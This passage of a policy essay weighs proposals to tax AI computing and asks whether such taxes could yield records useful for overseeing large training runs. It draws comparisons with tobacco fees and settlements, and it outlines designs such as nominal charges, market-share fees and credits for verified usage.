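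In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They prefer taxes on what consumers buy, including a token tax that exempts sales to businesses. According to a summary on TaxProf Blog, the token tax would apply to somebody who used ChatGPT to write a love letter but not to somebody who used it to build an advertising campaign.

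A tax base limited to consumer purchases is close to the worst possible one for an overseer. It leaves out training, because no consumer buys a training run, and every company that uses AI in its own work. The more closely a token tax follows the economists' advice, the less an overseer could learn from the tax returns about large-scale computing.

The objection to taxing compute also holds only for a time. Korinek and Lockwood describe a later stage in which AI systems run their own businesses and reinvest most of what they earn, so that taxes on wages and consumer spending both miss much of the economy. At that stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI's capital directly. In their simplest model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent. On a new $25,000 chip, that is $1,000 a year, or about $0.11 for every hour in the year.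 Hiding became profitable at roughly that rate in the earlier evasion example, so even a tax with a sound economic basis might make the records less reliable.

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, attacks the tax on nearly every ground. He argues that it would raise the price of everything made with AI and eventually reduce wages, because investors can take their capital elsewhere and leave workers with fewer tools. He even suggests that the right corrective tax might be negative. A firm that trains models or buys chips may help others learn to do it more cheaply, and economists usually recommend subsidising activities with such benefits. But he is sceptical of this argument too, since anyone can assert that AI has large side effects, good or bad.

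Albrecht also doubts that anyone could write the definition. A narrow one would let firms relabel their work, while a broad one would tax video games and phones. He quotes Korinek's own estimate that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" without making much difference.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, makes four arguments. The tax would slow productivity growth, which official forecasters already expect to average only 1.4 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035. It would send investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. It would do little for the tax base, because labour's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined, and the average fall over the past 73 years has been about 0.1 per cent a year. Finally, ITIF thinks AI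 is very unlikely to cause mass unemployment, since at most about 8 per cent of jobs are at high risk of automation. The last two arguments rely heavily on past experience, and supporters of the tax expect AI's effects to be different.

The Tax Policy Center says the two goals of the proposals, slowing AI and raising money, "pull in opposite directions", because a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base, while a tax that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI much. The base of a tax on training compute also shrinks as training becomes more efficient. The centre would rather Congress taxed capital income in general.

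Much of this case is about high rates. Albrecht notes that the economic waste from a tax grows with the square of the rate. By that rule, a tax of $0.01 per chip-hour would waste one four-hundredth as much as a tax of $0.20. A tax that low would also give firms little reason to leave the country. It would raise little money, which would be a serious defect if the tax were meant to pay for a basic income, but not if it were meant to produce records. The problem of definition remains, though it is milder for a register of large data centres, because including a few irrelevant sites would not cost them much.

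Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that they consider taxes only as a way to raise revenue, not as a way to make developers pay for social harms or for the risk of human extinction. Their paper is therefore good evidence against using a compute tax to raise money, but it has little bearing on whether a nominal tax would be worth having for the records it produces.

### What supporters say

Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* divides supporters into people who want to slow AI down and people who want to replace revenue from labour taxes, and neither group is asking for the records.

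Simon Johnson belongs to the first group. The Cato Institute, which disagrees with him, quotes him calling the tax "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. His stated reason is the effect on workers, so his support shouldn't count as support for using the tax to make AI safer.

Serious economic research supports slowing automation. Dartmouth's *Study* (2022) describes a model by economists at Dartmouth and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which firms automate too fast and should automate half as fast. A firm counts the gains to its shareholders but not the losses of the workers it displaces, many of whom can't borrow enough to support themselves while they retrain. One of the economists, Nathan Zorzi, concludes that governments should tax automation while those workers move to other jobs.

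Korinek and Lockwood accept a version of this. They argue that when compensating the losers afterwards is costly, taxing technology that replaces workers can steer inventors towards technology that helps workers, and that the same reasoning applies to taxes on compute or tokens. They add that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel go further, according to TaxProf Blog, arguing that advanced AI and robotics will undermine the usual reason for not taxing capital, which is that workers need machines to be productive.

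Reason replies that computing is not a vice like smoking. A tax on all AI computing would also raise the price of medical research and translation. This is a good objection to any flat tax meant to change behaviour, because the tax applies equally to computing that replaces workers and computing that helps them.

Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, think nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly help them. In their economic model, a tax set for a world where AI replaces workers does great damage in a world where AI helps them, and vice versa. They propose a national sales tax on AI use. An independent labour-market body would link the rate to real wages or to unemployment caused by AI. If wages rose, the rate could become negative, and the government would then pay people to use AI.

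Switching from a tax on AI use to a subsidy would be awkward for an overseer. Firms that had a reason to report too little use under the tax would have a reason to report too much under the subsidy. Officials who had spent years looking for unreported computing would have to look for invented computing instead, and the records from before and after the switch might not be comparable.

Casar wants one tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". The two aims can coexist, since even a tax that fails to slow job losses raises money for people who lose their jobs. But the programme would get the least money if the tax succeeded in discouraging AI. Ramzanali lists a wider range of purposes, including checking corporate power and making data centres bear the costs they impose on their neighbours. Better records would help with both, though he doesn't limit himself to a single tax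 for all his purposes.

### Governments that come to need the money

A government that earns money from AI may become reluctant to restrict it. American tobacco policy is an example. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states, agreeing to make yearly payments that would fall if cigarette sales fell. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than 30 states that had sued the industry then asked the court to reduce the bond, and the judge did so.

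However, many of the same states later raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in restaurants. Their need for the money made them protect the company from bankruptcy, but it didn't stop them from discouraging smoking.

Even the $1.4 billion in the example is less than 0.03 per cent of what the US government collects in a year, so losing it during a pause in AI training would barely affect the federal budget, but it would immediately affect any programme that depended on the tax. Casar's bill would put its revenue into a trust fund for jobs in childcare, health care, construction and other fields, according to Thomson Reuters. If a safety regulator asked for a halt to large training runs, the people running the programmes the fund supported, and the members of Congress whose districts benefited, might oppose it.

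Sanders's bill would create a much larger stake. A public fund that owned half of every big AI company would lose billions if a safety rule lowered their share prices. The government's board members would learn a lot about each company, but the fund's stake would also give them a reason to keep quiet about what they learned.

Virginia's data-centre electricity tax has a partial safeguard, although it probably wasn't designed for this purpose. The state refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year, so once it reaches that cap, further growth in power use brings it no more revenue from the tax.

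### Paying for permission

Firms might also come to see the tax as the price of taking risks. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found this effect when six day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to charge a small fine to parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but that the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy.

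The comparison with AI is limited because parents already knew they were supposed to be on time, whereas there is no general rule against training a large model. A tax on chip-hours therefore has less of a norm to weaken. The danger is greater for a tax that the government presents as the price of catastrophic risk. A lab that had paid $10 million for a model's expected harm could argue to Congress or a court that it had already compensated the public.

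Lawmakers can at least block the legal version of that argument. Under the federal gambling tax law, paying the tax doesn't protect anyone from prosecution under other laws. A compute tax law could include the same provision and add that a filed return is not an approval of the model.

### Large bills for harmless computing

The tax would also charge the wrong amounts if it were meant to reflect danger. The 2023 executive order set a general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a threshold of only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. On H100-type chips at 40 per cent of peak speed, a run at the biological threshold takes about 69,000 chip-hours. At $0.05 per chip-hour, the tax would be around $3,500, compared with $3.5 million for a run at the general threshold. The officials who wrote the order evidently didn't think a general model at its threshold was a thousand times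 as dangerous as a biological model at its own.

The mismatch also grows over time. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that pace, if a model took 33 million chip-hours to train, an equally capable one would take about 4 million two years later. The tax would fall from $1.7 million to about $200,000.

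This is a much bigger problem for a corrective tax than for a monitoring tax. An official who learns that a lab used 33 million chip-hours on one job can ask what the job was, and the $1.7 million bill doesn't have to reflect the answer. But the official would probably never ask about a small biological model. Raising the tax rate wouldn't change that, and lowering the reporting threshold to 69,000 chip-hours would add a great many harmless jobs to the register. A rule that applied only to biological models would work better and wouldn't need a tax.

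### The tobacco fee

If the aim is to pay for a regulator, Congress could charge the industry a fee and reserve the money for that purpose, as it does with tobacco. Fees on tobacco companies cover the entire budget of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) centre that regulates tobacco products.

Congress sets the total that the FDA collects in tobacco user fees, which is $712 million for the 2026 fiscal year, rather than a fixed amount per cigarette. The FDA divides this total among six classes of product in proportion to an estimate of the federal excise tax on each. FDA's *Tobacco User Fee Assessment Formulation by Product Class* assigns 83.9 per cent of the total to cigarettes and 13.6 per cent to cigars, based on 2024 figures from the federal Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau. Within each class, companies pay according to their market share.

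Under this arrangement, a safety regulator uses tax records, which is the fourth link in the argument from tax to oversight. The 2009 law behind the fee requires the FDA to arrange regular transfers of the data it needs from the tax authorities and to respect their confidentiality rules. Tobacco taxes are in subtitle E, the part of the tax code with the exception for other federal agencies. However, the FDA uses the figures mainly to send out bills rather than to decide which products are dangerous.

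Fixing the total also removes one conflict of interest, because the regulator's budget doesn't depend on how well the product it regulates sells. If Americans smoke less, the excise raises less money, but the FDA still gets its $712 million.

The six product classes are out of date, however, because they don't include e-cigarettes, which now take up much of the FDA's attention. In November 2025, according to Tobacco Reporter, Congress required the FDA to spend at least $200 million of the fees on enforcing its e-cigarette rules. Makers of cigarettes and cigars therefore pay most of the cost of policing a rival product whose makers pay nothing. The FDA has sought the power to charge makers of the newer products since its 2020 budget request, and expected to raise about $100 million a year. An opinion column in The Blaze, *The FDA can't get its story straight about reducing tobacco-related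 dangers*, calls this "a money grab".

The total has not kept up with costs either. The U.S. Senate's *Resources To Prevent Youth Vaping Act*, introduced in March 2026, shows that the total has been $712 million since 2019. The bill would raise it to $826.2 million for 2027 and extend the fee to the newer products. A compute fee that listed today's chip types could fail in the same way when AI labs moved to a new type.

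A regulator funded by a reserved fee still depends on Congress and may also depend on the industry. Congress decides each year how much the FDA may collect in fees and spend, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* explains. Fees of all kinds will cover nearly 51 per cent of the FDA's 2026 budget, a record, according to the National Law Review. Drug companies negotiate with the FDA over the review deadlines that come with their fees, and Congress has to renew those fees every five years. The tobacco fee has no expiry date and involves no such negotiation, so it is the better model for a body that may have to tell AI labs to stop.

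AI evaluation in the United States receives far less money than tobacco regulation. For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The FDA's tobacco fee brings in about 70 times as much. The draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would authorise $100 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money later.

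The main tax proposals would spend their revenue on things other than AI oversight. Casar's would fund jobs programmes. Salinas expects her electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, and Thomson Reuters lists public lands, affordable housing, infrastructure and hazardous waste clean-up as possible uses. About 6 per cent of that sum would cover the draft centre's whole authorisation. Faivre and Cen, who want AI taxes to fund regulators, warn that an industry can gain political influence over a tax.

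### Designs that loosen the conflict

The simplest way to reconcile the aims is to use separate taxes. Congress could tax profits to raise money and impose a nominal charge on computing to monitor it. Korinek and Lockwood note that if chipmakers earn monopoly profits, taxing those profits raises money efficiently, because the companies would make the chips anyway. The Tax Policy Center agrees that a tax on true windfalls doesn't reduce investment, but warns that they are hard to capture and that the revenue may be years away.

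A nominal charge of $0.01 per chip-hour would raise $100 million from the 10 billion chip-hours in the example, the same amount as the draft authorisation for the centre. The charge should stay above zero, given what happened to the firearms registry when Congress cut the silencer tax to zero.

The tax office would have little reason to enforce a nominal rate. A hidden run of 33 million chip-hours would cost the government only about $330,000, which might not pay for the auditors and engineers needed to find it. A fine of 75 per cent of the tax would also be trivial, so Congress would have to set the fine per hidden chip-hour instead. In the earlier example of a lab that wanted to avoid a $5 million safety review, the fine would have to be about $0.21 per chip-hour, or 21 times the tax, before honest reporting became cheaper.

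A fee on the largest users could follow the tobacco model. Suppose Congress wants $100 million a year from the companies that use the most compute, which together use 8 billion chip-hours. A company with 2 billion of those hours would owe a quarter of the total, or $25 million. If it hid 500 million hours, its share would fall to a fifth, or $20 million. The other companies would have to pay the missing $5 million, so they would have a reason to report a competitor's undeclared data centre to the regulator.

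The government would collect $100 million either way, so officials would again have no financial reason to check what companies report. The FDA avoids this problem because the tax bureau, which does lose money when a company under-reports, has already checked the figures. A compute fee could not rely on such checks unless Congress also passed a similar tax. The size limit would also need to be set carefully, because companies just above it would try to look smaller, as Spanish firms did to avoid the Large Taxpayers Unit.

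The third design charges less tax on chip-hours with verified records. Congress might set the tax at $0.05 per chip-hour and refund $0.04 for every hour that an approved meter or an independent auditor had verified. Kazakhstan's levy on crypto miners already works roughly like this, with a much higher rate for miners without a working electricity meter. For the 33-million-chip-hour run, a lab would owe about $1.7 million without verification and $330,000 with it. The savings of more than $1.3 million would help the lab pay for the meters.

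A credit wouldn't persuade a lab that expected a safety review to cost more than $1.3 million. It would also leave a smaller version of the original conflict. The tax would raise $180 million if firms verified 8 billion of the 10 billion chip-hours, but only $100 million if they verified all of them. A government that had come to rely on the extra $80 million might be slow to approve new meters. Congress could prevent this by promising the safety agency a fixed sum from the tax, as it does with the tobacco fee, and letting the rest vary without assigning it to any programme.
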